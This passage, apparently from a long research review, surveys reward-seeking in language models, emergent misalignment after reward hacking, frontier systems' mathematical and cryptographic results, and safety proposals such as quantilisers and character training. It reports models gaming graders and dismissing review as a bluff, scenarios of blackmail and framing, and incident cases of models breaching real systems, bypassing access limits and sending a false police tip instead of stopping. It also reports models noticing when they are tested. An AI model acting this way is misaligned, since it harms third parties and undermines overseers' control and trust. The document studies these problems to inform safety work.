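*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, describes a simpler test on the same checkpoints. The user asks for an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3, whichever wording of the instructions the researchers used. During training, the model also became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow hints labelled "cost"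 or "loss". It even followed a hint written in an obscure programming language, which it decoded step by step in its reasoning, so it was responding to the hint's meaning rather than to a particular word.

Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would read its reasoning afterwards. In some of those attempts, its reasoning included the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

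Tests like this can detect reward-seeking, but they are poor at measuring how much of it there is. In their own experiment, Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one's preference was no stronger, and in many comparisons it was weaker. When the user's message stated the preferences, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over the two other authorities by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose, it slightly favoured the other authorities instead, by 9 and 5 points. One transcript contains speculation that the grader's stated preference might be a trap.

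The team concludes that awareness of the test spoils the measurement, and the reversal in GPT-5.5 supports this. But another reason they reject the prompt-based ranking is that they expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and that argument can't count as evidence that it grew. The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would also shrink its gap. The evidence for growth therefore comes mainly from the document method. The team searched about 80,000 transcripts from that method and found just one in which a model suspected that the implanted information was false. However, a model could have doubts that it doesn't write down, and the team isn't sure the method will work on more capable models.

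### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of some exploits, through its prompt or synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those exploits worked. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the model learned the exploits and, in some evaluations, also pretended to be aligned and behaved in ways resembling sabotage.

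Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat, either by exiting the program before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so nearly every time.

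The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour unrelated to programming tests. In one scenario, the model is a trading assistant. It learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. The models that had learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across the ten measures, depending on the run. Misbehaviour didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so learning to cheat, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have caused the increase.

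The result also depended on how the training prompt described cheating. When the prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour, models cheated just as readily but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. A pure reward-seeker would have little reason to frame a colleague in a scenario that offers no reward. The spread from cheating to other misconduct looks more like a model that has learned from human text what sort of character cheats and has begun to behave like one. This is dangerous, but it is closer to Byrnes's picture of imitation than to an optimiser with a flawed target.

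It is also unclear how often the spread occurs. OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid's tests on the o3 checkpoints and found no such misbehaviour, although the rate of successful reward hacking in that training was very low. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning to exploit a wide range of coding tasks, but they did not become noticeably worse on tests like MacDiarmid's. Fine-tuning on insecure code, by contrast, does make both models broadly misaligned. The cheating carried over unevenly to unfamiliar tasks, where the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed. This suggests that they had learned a collection of tricks more than a determined search for reward.

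Whether models extend reward hacking to new exploits also depends on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned models on some of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on others. Qwen models exploited the unfamiliar flaws more often only when asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment suggests that the document method can backfire. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, hoping that a model that believed this wouldn't become misaligned when it later learned to cheat. The model appeared to believe it and defended the view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents.

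In their experiments, documents had predictable effects when they created a new association, but unpredictable effects when they contradicted one the model already had. Højmark's models had no earlier association between graders and quotation marks, so the results on coding style are relatively safe from this problem. A model probably has existing associations about whether graders reward honesty, so the figures of 87% and 9% are less reliable.

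### What kind of target?

These experiments provide fairly good evidence about what the models aim for. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour to match a newly learned preference across several coding styles and many kinds of task, including when honesty was at stake. No training task had rewarded the invented preferences, so a fixed set of habits from training wouldn't explain this. The model carried over a tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do it, and the target of that tendency can change whenever the grader changes.

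This partly fits johnswentworth's prediction that training on varied tasks would favour a procedure that accepts new goals. But using single quotes instead of double quotes takes no search, and breaking a promise takes only slightly more, since the forbidden tool is already available. The experiments therefore don't show how well the models would plan to please a grader if doing so were difficult. The agentic programming exercises were closer to real work than the short tasks, and they gave weaker evidence that the tendency had grown, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often on those exercises.

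Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on the kind of task rather than as a fixed trait. A model might reason about graders when writing code, which was always scored in training, but not when discussing a holiday with a user.

The experiments also don't show why a model wants the grader's approval. It may want approval for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. The difference matters when nobody is grading, because a terminal reward-seeker then has nothing in particular to pursue, while an instrumental one could start acting on the goal it had been protecting. Both behave the same way under supervision, and the contrastive method can't distinguish them.

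*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post from Apollo, says that today's models are probably terminal reward-seekers, though there is likely a continuum between the two kinds of reward-seeker. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter supported this view by arguing that a model with a hidden long-term plan would be foolish to take such obvious bait, because doing so reveals that it is misaligned. The post's author replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any training to appear aligned, and could reasonably expect that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily over a toy test. The author doubted that this model could pursue a long-term plan, but thought its reasoning was too tangled to show which kind of reward-seeker it was.

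In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its behaviour in training will affect what it becomes. Such reasoning is one kind of evidence for instrumental reward-seeking.

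## The record of frontier systems in use

Outside researchers can seldom run controlled experiments on the strongest models, so most of what they know comes from what those models have done. Two essays predicted where the models would do best. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do everything that is both solvable and easy to check.

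*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, lists five conditions that Wei thinks make a task easy to check: answers are objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, a program can check many answers at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank answers, not just pass or fail them. Developers can create these conditions, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance.

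The speed of checking matters because training needs so many checks. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. A single computer could check them all in two months at one second each. If each check took a professional an hour, checking them all would take about 2,650 years of full-time work.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. Karpathy expected models to improve quickly at such tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts. In the part of the post that MarketNews reproduces, he said that progress on other tasks depends on imitation or on skills happening to generalise, "fingers crossed". He expected progress to be slower on creative work, strategic work and anything that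 needs context and common sense.

The record of frontier systems in use bears on premise 2. If training produces a general method, ability should spread from checkable tasks to other tasks, whereas if it produces many separate skills, ability should stay limited to checkable tasks and ones much like them.

### Open problems that a computer can check

Mathematics meets most of Wei's conditions. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved or made progress on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It therefore fully solved about one in 17 of the problems it tried. At least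 three of the results are of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

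These figures rule out a best-of-n loop, which writes many complete proofs and picks the best, as the explanation for the typical result. A 50-page proof takes something like 50,000 tokens, so 20 million tokens are enough for only 400 complete drafts, and picking the best of 400 supplies less than 9 bits of optimisation. Even 100 times as many drafts would add only 6.6 bits. Nearly all the optimisation must therefore have come from how the model chose the steps. Either training had given the model extremely good first guesses, or the model tested and dropped ideas as it went along, or both.

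One of the new proofs, which has a Lean certificate, settles the Unique Games Conjecture. For many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless a large class of apparently hard problems turns out to be easy. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans had so far understood hardly any of the release's proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper containing the new proof impossible to read without AI help, and asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together some of its central claims from remarks scattered through the text.

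Cryptography also has fairly clear checks, because an attack either reduces the work needed to break a scheme or it doesn't. Anthropic's July 2026 report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves its key strength, which is counted in bits, so a strength of 128 bits would fall to 64 and the attacker would need 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

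The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, far more than the cost of a typical OpenAI result. The system around the model may have done some of the search. A person also steered the model. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work with instructions not to look for "low hanging fruit" and to do proper research.

Announcements like these usually leave out the failures. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* a few days after the HAWK result, Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The October release did give the number attempted. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the cost per result, including failures, was almost eleven times the reported average. The success rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues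 note that OpenAI reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, compared with about 9% in October.

### Search, recombination and new constructions

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued that AI's mathematical results were of two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find among so many possibilities, but quick to check once an AI had found it. Other results applied a known technique to a problem that nobody had thought to use it on. An OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Schneier and his co-author think an expert in algebraic number theory would probably have succeeded too, but no such expert had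 a reason to try.

They had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, though they guessed that this would happen fairly soon. If that were still the whole record, it would fit a system that searches widely through what people already know.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples in the October release, or 21% of the results. Most of the others are general proofs, but a general proof can still be made of familiar parts. One of the most important concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that there are no zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. The 199-page paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result was unusually expensive, since OpenAI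 didn't get it by its standard procedure. It was superseded in November, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself.

The Unique Games proof is harder to fit into either of Schneier's categories. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a quick test detect errors. Moshkovitz says that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a strange recursive construction, and that the code is neither of the two she would have recognised. She still suspects that a proof exists using a more natural code. So the model doesn't seem to have found a proof that specialists had come close to but overlooked.

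Another result in the release is about whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because the expected proof needed a way of defining the whole numbers inside the fractions that nobody could find. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which looks more like building a theory than anything on Schneier's list.

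A new code inside one proof is much less than a new branch of mathematics, and people will be better able to judge how original these proofs are once they understand them. But "imitator" is already a poor description of a system that produces constructions no person had written down. The release is compatible with Byrnes's picture of new results built from long chains of familiar steps, but nobody can predict what the system will produce by looking at what people have produced before.

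### Work that is harder to check

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

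OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the work that the company's researchers give to agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the extremes: the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

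| Work | Can a program check the result? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | 9% (including partial progress) |
| Code that serves models | Largely, by testing its output and speed | 25% |
| Freelance projects | Seldom | 41% |
| Monitoring training runs | Partly, once the run is over | 79% |

Compared with people, AI does far better at mathematics than at freelance work, as Wei and Karpathy predicted. The table appears to show the reverse of the verifier's law, since the success rate is lowest on the work that is easiest to check. But the percentages aren't comparable, because no mathematician had solved the problems in the first row, while a human professional had finished every project in the third.

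The research tasks fit the law less well. Serving code is fairly easy to check, since a program can compare its output with the old version's and time both. Deciding whether a training run has gone wrong seems to take more judgement, yet the agents are much better at it. Perhaps a lot of monitoring is routine, and perhaps serving code depends on the structure of a large private system, which a model has to work out afresh each time. Researchers also presumably hand over work that they think an agent might manage, so the 46% isn't a success rate for AI research in general.

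Progress on freelance work has been faster than I-can't-check-it tasks should allow under a strict reading of the law.

The score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although most of the projects have no automatic check. Skills from mathematics and programming may have spread to this work, or developers may have made the work checkable, as Wei said they could. A marking scheme for an advertisement or a floor plan replaces the question "is this good?" with twenty narrower ones, which another model can answer during training. Lambert describes such marking schemes as part of current practice. The companies don't publish which tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise each explanation accounts for.

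### One method or many skills?

Agents with a general method could still have an uneven record, since even a good planner will do badly at improving a company's servers without having seen them before. If the agents have a general method and lack only knowledge, giving them the notes that an experienced engineer relies on should bring their serving code up to the level of their other work. If they instead have a collection of trained skills, the notes should help much less than practice on that kind of task.

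The mathematical results are the best evidence for a general method. One model, usually given one prompt per problem, got results across most broad areas of mathematics. The ability also appeared quickly. OpenAI began training the model on August 28. By September 21, when OpenAI published *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other problems. OpenAI says the pace surprised its own mathematicians.

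An open problem in mathematics is a new goal in a familiar setting, which is where johnswentworth expected a general searcher to do well. But all areas of mathematics share a standard of proof and much of their style of reasoning, so success across them shows breadth within one setting. The gap between 79% and 25% on tasks inside a single company suggests that this breadth doesn't extend evenly to other work. The record fits a method that is general within mathematics, but how well it works elsewhere is much less certain.

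It is also unclear how much of this ability came from search and checking. Finding out would require testing the model from before its reinforcement learning on the same 4,000 problems, with the same tools and amount of computing, much as researchers have done with small open models. OpenAI has published no such comparison. It released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". Ten summaries can't show how often the model searched and how often it went straight to a good idea.

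People also chose nearly all the goals in this record. In September 2026, in an earlier report on research acceleration, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. We can therefore learn a lot from these successes about how well a model pursues a goal it is given, but very little about which goals it would pursue otherwise. The cases in which models did something nobody had asked for are better evidence of that.

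### Actions that nobody asked for

The most serious known cases happened during security tests. Developers often test hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had, during testing, gained access to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published its findings and said it was strengthening its security and monitoring. The incident led to a Senate hearing in September, at which METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about AI agent incidents (2026).

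After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had compromised the systems of real organisations. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, among transcripts its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet.

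That detail weakens these four cases as evidence of a bad goal. A model that believes it is attacking a practice target may be doing what its instructions allow, in which case the fault lies in what people told it. The cases still show how important it is for a model to detect when its instructions don't match the world.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Two runs picked at random would differ in this respect about a third of the time, which is fairly inconsistent behaviour by the measure that Hägele and colleagues use. But the 34 good runs don't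 undo the effects of the nine bad ones, and a tester who had stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Less serious cases also came from ordinary internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

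In a case *Fortune* covered in October 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so such behaviour doesn't require frontier ability.

In most of the October cases, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes its models' misbehaviour partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is close to what premises 3 and 4 predict, because the task as stated leaves out most of what people care about.

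Other explanations fit the same behaviour. Training that rewards finished tasks would strengthen a habit of trying another way when one is blocked, and that habit would apply to a fee or an access limit as much as to a software bug. Systems could also have learned the behaviour from human text, which contains many examples of people getting round restrictions. Incident reports contain no comparisons that would separate these explanations. Developers could make such comparisons, like those in the reward-seeking experiments, for instance by rerunning the same tasks after making it clear that a website is real, or with full credit for stopping and reporting the obstacle.

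The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often models are willing to act this way. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do the same thing, so four in 481 million is not comparable with AISI's 9 in 43. AISI's tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so their results don't show what ordinary users should expect.

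### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of its main claims are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

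METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

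METR's reason matters for premise 4, that strong pursuit of an imperfect target is dangerous. If a system is safe mainly because it is weak, its record so far is little evidence that its target is a good one, and is reassuring only while the system stays weak. On OpenAI's research tasks, the success rate doubled in seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to know when the limits METR relied on have gone. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its own argument, that a model's capabilities and its inclination to misuse them might change suddenly with scale.

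## Safety measures for strong optimisers, and how they have been tested

The right safety measure depends on what kind of system developers have built. If it will pursue any goal it receives, they need to give it a good one. If the danger comes from pursuing an imperfect target too hard, they can limit how hard the system pursues it or improve the check. If the system still behaves mostly like a character learned from human text, they can train that character. Researchers have tested character training and better checks on language models, but the proposals for ideal optimisers are still mostly theoretical.

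### A box that optimises perfectly

In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set aside all doubts about how well AI systems optimise. He imagined a magic box, Opt, that accepts any program U that scores strings of n bits:

Opt(U) = the string x that maximises U(x)

The box does this with n times the computation needed to score one string. For strings of 100 bits, that is 100 evaluations, while trying every string would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

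Using the box twice is enough to build a dangerous system. The builder first collects data from many sensors, including a reward signal, and has the box find a program that predicts the data well. The builder then has the box find a policy that earns a high reward when interacting with that program. Christiano expects this policy to acquire influence in the world if it plans far ahead and can't easily tamper with the reward signal, because influence helps it earn reward.

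Christiano asks whether someone could use the same box to build a system that gains influence just as effectively as the dangerous one, but uses it to keep people secure and still responds to their instructions. The safe system should need at most a constant factor more resources. He proposes searching for a second policy that answers questions using all the information encoded in the first policy, so that people could ask it what to do. He leaves open how to write a score that rewards such answers.

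A commenter worried that the box might return a program containing a mesa-optimiser. Christiano replied that the box could also help to catch one. Given a test for bad behaviour, the box can search for an input on which a policy fails, and the developers can refuse to run the policy if it finds one. In the worst case, the resulting system does nothing. Even a perfect search depends on a good test, though, and the commenter doubted that anyone could write one, because a deceptive policy might adapt its behaviour to what the test could detect.

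Nobody in the discussion had a solution. Christiano thought a proof that no solution exists would also be useful, and only slightly bad news for real machine learning. Real training improves a model in small steps, so developers can use the current model to help judge the next one, which the box doesn't allow.

### Changing the goal of a search

Johnswentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* relies on finding a search inside the network. He calls it "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

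1. Find the network's internal concept for a suitable target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the general-purpose search procedure that the network uses to make plans.
3. Connect the concept to the procedure's goal input.

If this worked, developers could set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good target. Johnswentworth thought "user intention" would probably be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values". He expected developers to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search could do any harm. He didn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence.

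The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the networks people care about probably won't contain such a component. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then its success would depend mostly on generating good candidates, and a new goal for the final comparison wouldn't change which candidates it generates. Johnswentworth answered that when a search calls itself on smaller problems, developers need to change only the outermost goal. He said people seem to work like this, and described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure, but still expected networks to be much more specialised.

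Another commenter illustrated the problem with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish contains a search, and a programmer could set it to maximise its number of pawns instead of its chance of winning. But its rules for judging positions and its stored table of endgames are all about winning, so the retargeted program would have little to guide its search. Johnswentworth expects many heuristics to carry over to new goals, and thinks that a system too specialised to retarget may not be general enough to be very dangerous.

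Experiments so far give the retargeting proposal little support. The Sokoban agent returns to its original aim once researchers stop interfering, and Hanna and Ameisen found several planning mechanisms in language models instead of one. The closest thing to retargeting in a large model is probably the o3 experiment with invented documents, but it worked by changing the model's beliefs, and the target was still the grader's approval.

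The tools that retargeting needs are also not close to ready. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks.

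### Limiting how far a system can go

Developers can also keep an imperfect target and optimise it less. The simplest way is early stopping, and DeepSeek-AI did something similar with R1's preference-based rewards. But to know when to stop, developers need a second measure that shows when real quality has stopped rising, and if that measure were very good, they could train on it instead.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a more exact limit, Jessica Taylor's quantiliser. Her motivating example was a system built to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as what a person or a base model would do. It ranks them by estimated score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

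Suppose q is 1%. Every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. For any kind of harm,

chance of harm = (base chance of a harmful action in the top 1%) / 0.01 ≤ 100 × (base chance of harm)

If the base model would do something disastrous once in a million attempts, the quantiliser will do it at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%. The limit holds however wrong the score is, so nobody has to foresee the score's flaws.

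The more common penalty on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because it limits only the average change in log-probability across actions. Suppose a disastrous action has a base probability of one in a billion, and a trained model takes it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The action is now ten million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. A 1% quantiliser has a divergence of 4.6 nats, yet it could raise the action's probability to at most one in ten million.

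Best-of-n has a guarantee like the quantiliser's. The best of 100 attempts can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, so harm is at most 100 times as likely as in a single attempt. Training has no such limit, because it can keep raising the probability of an action from one update to the next.

The drawback is that the limit applies to good actions as well as harmful ones. Average scores in the table are in standard deviations above the base model's average, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The last column is for a task that the base model completes once in a million attempts, with a score that perfectly distinguishes success from failure.

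| Fraction kept | Greatest increase in any harm | Average score | Chance of completing the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 times | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 times | 4.9 | certain |

*Explained simply quantilizers* describes the fraction as a setting that users can adjust to their tolerance for risk. That works well for ordinary tasks. R1-Zero's average score on AIME rose about fivefold in training, well within a hundredfold limit. But the limit is least useful for the tasks that most need a strong optimiser. In Byrnes's example of a 20-step task, training raises the chance of success from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, and any limit loose enough to allow that would also allow almost any disaster.

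A quantiliser's guarantee also weakens over long tasks if it picks each step separately. With 20 steps, each picked from the top 1%, the limit for the whole task is 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, which is too high to offer any protection. To keep the overall limit at 100, the quantiliser has to choose among complete plans or limit each step to an increase of about 26%. Limits also compound over repeated training if each round measures its limit from the last round's model, as R1-Zero's training did whenever DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy.

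The base distribution also has to be fairly safe. According to *When to use quantilization*, a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. A base model trained on the internet may not meet that condition. Even if it does, a limit of 100 isn't enough when the possible harm is so large that even a one in 10,000 chance of it is too high.

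### Where better checks stop working

A better check addresses premise 3 directly. In mathematics, formal proof nearly solves the problem, because the proof checker Lean is very unlikely to accept a mistake, however persuasive. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean also accepts a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Programmers can use the same method to prove that a sorting program always returns a sorted list, but not to check whether a website has become more pleasant, because nobody can write down exactly what that means.

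Process supervision rewards each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In algebra, this can catch a wrong argument that reaches the right number. In business strategy, a sensible step may look odd until much later, so the grader has to guess which steps are good, and the model learns to write steps that the grader finds convincing. The method also covers only the reasoning that the grader can see. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

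Held-out tests, which developers keep out of training, work on a wider range of tasks. They reveal when a model has learned the particular questions or flaws of the training check, but they miss any flaw that both checks share. For example, if two panels of judges both prefer confident answers, a model trained to score well with one panel will also score well with the other.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but Anthropic's researchers found that it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

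Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers can't safely test what they most need to know, which is whether a system would refuse a real opportunity to escape human control. If the system failed, the result would be the disaster they wanted to prevent. However well they design their tests, they have to run them where the system has no such opportunity, and then rely on its good behaviour carrying over. His plan is to make a system follow instructions in safe situations, rule out that it is faking, study how its behaviour generalises until developers can predict what it will do when escape is possible, and then give it instructions that forbid seizing control. He considers the first three steps very difficult.

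### Training a character instead of a list of behaviours

If models still act largely from what they learned from human text, changing the character they learned may change how they generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of attempts on average.

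The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant acted just as well as before but also explained its ethical reasons. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

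The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. In it, a user described an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself or used tools. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated audits, while training on test-like scenarios hadn't improved those results.

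| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, with 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

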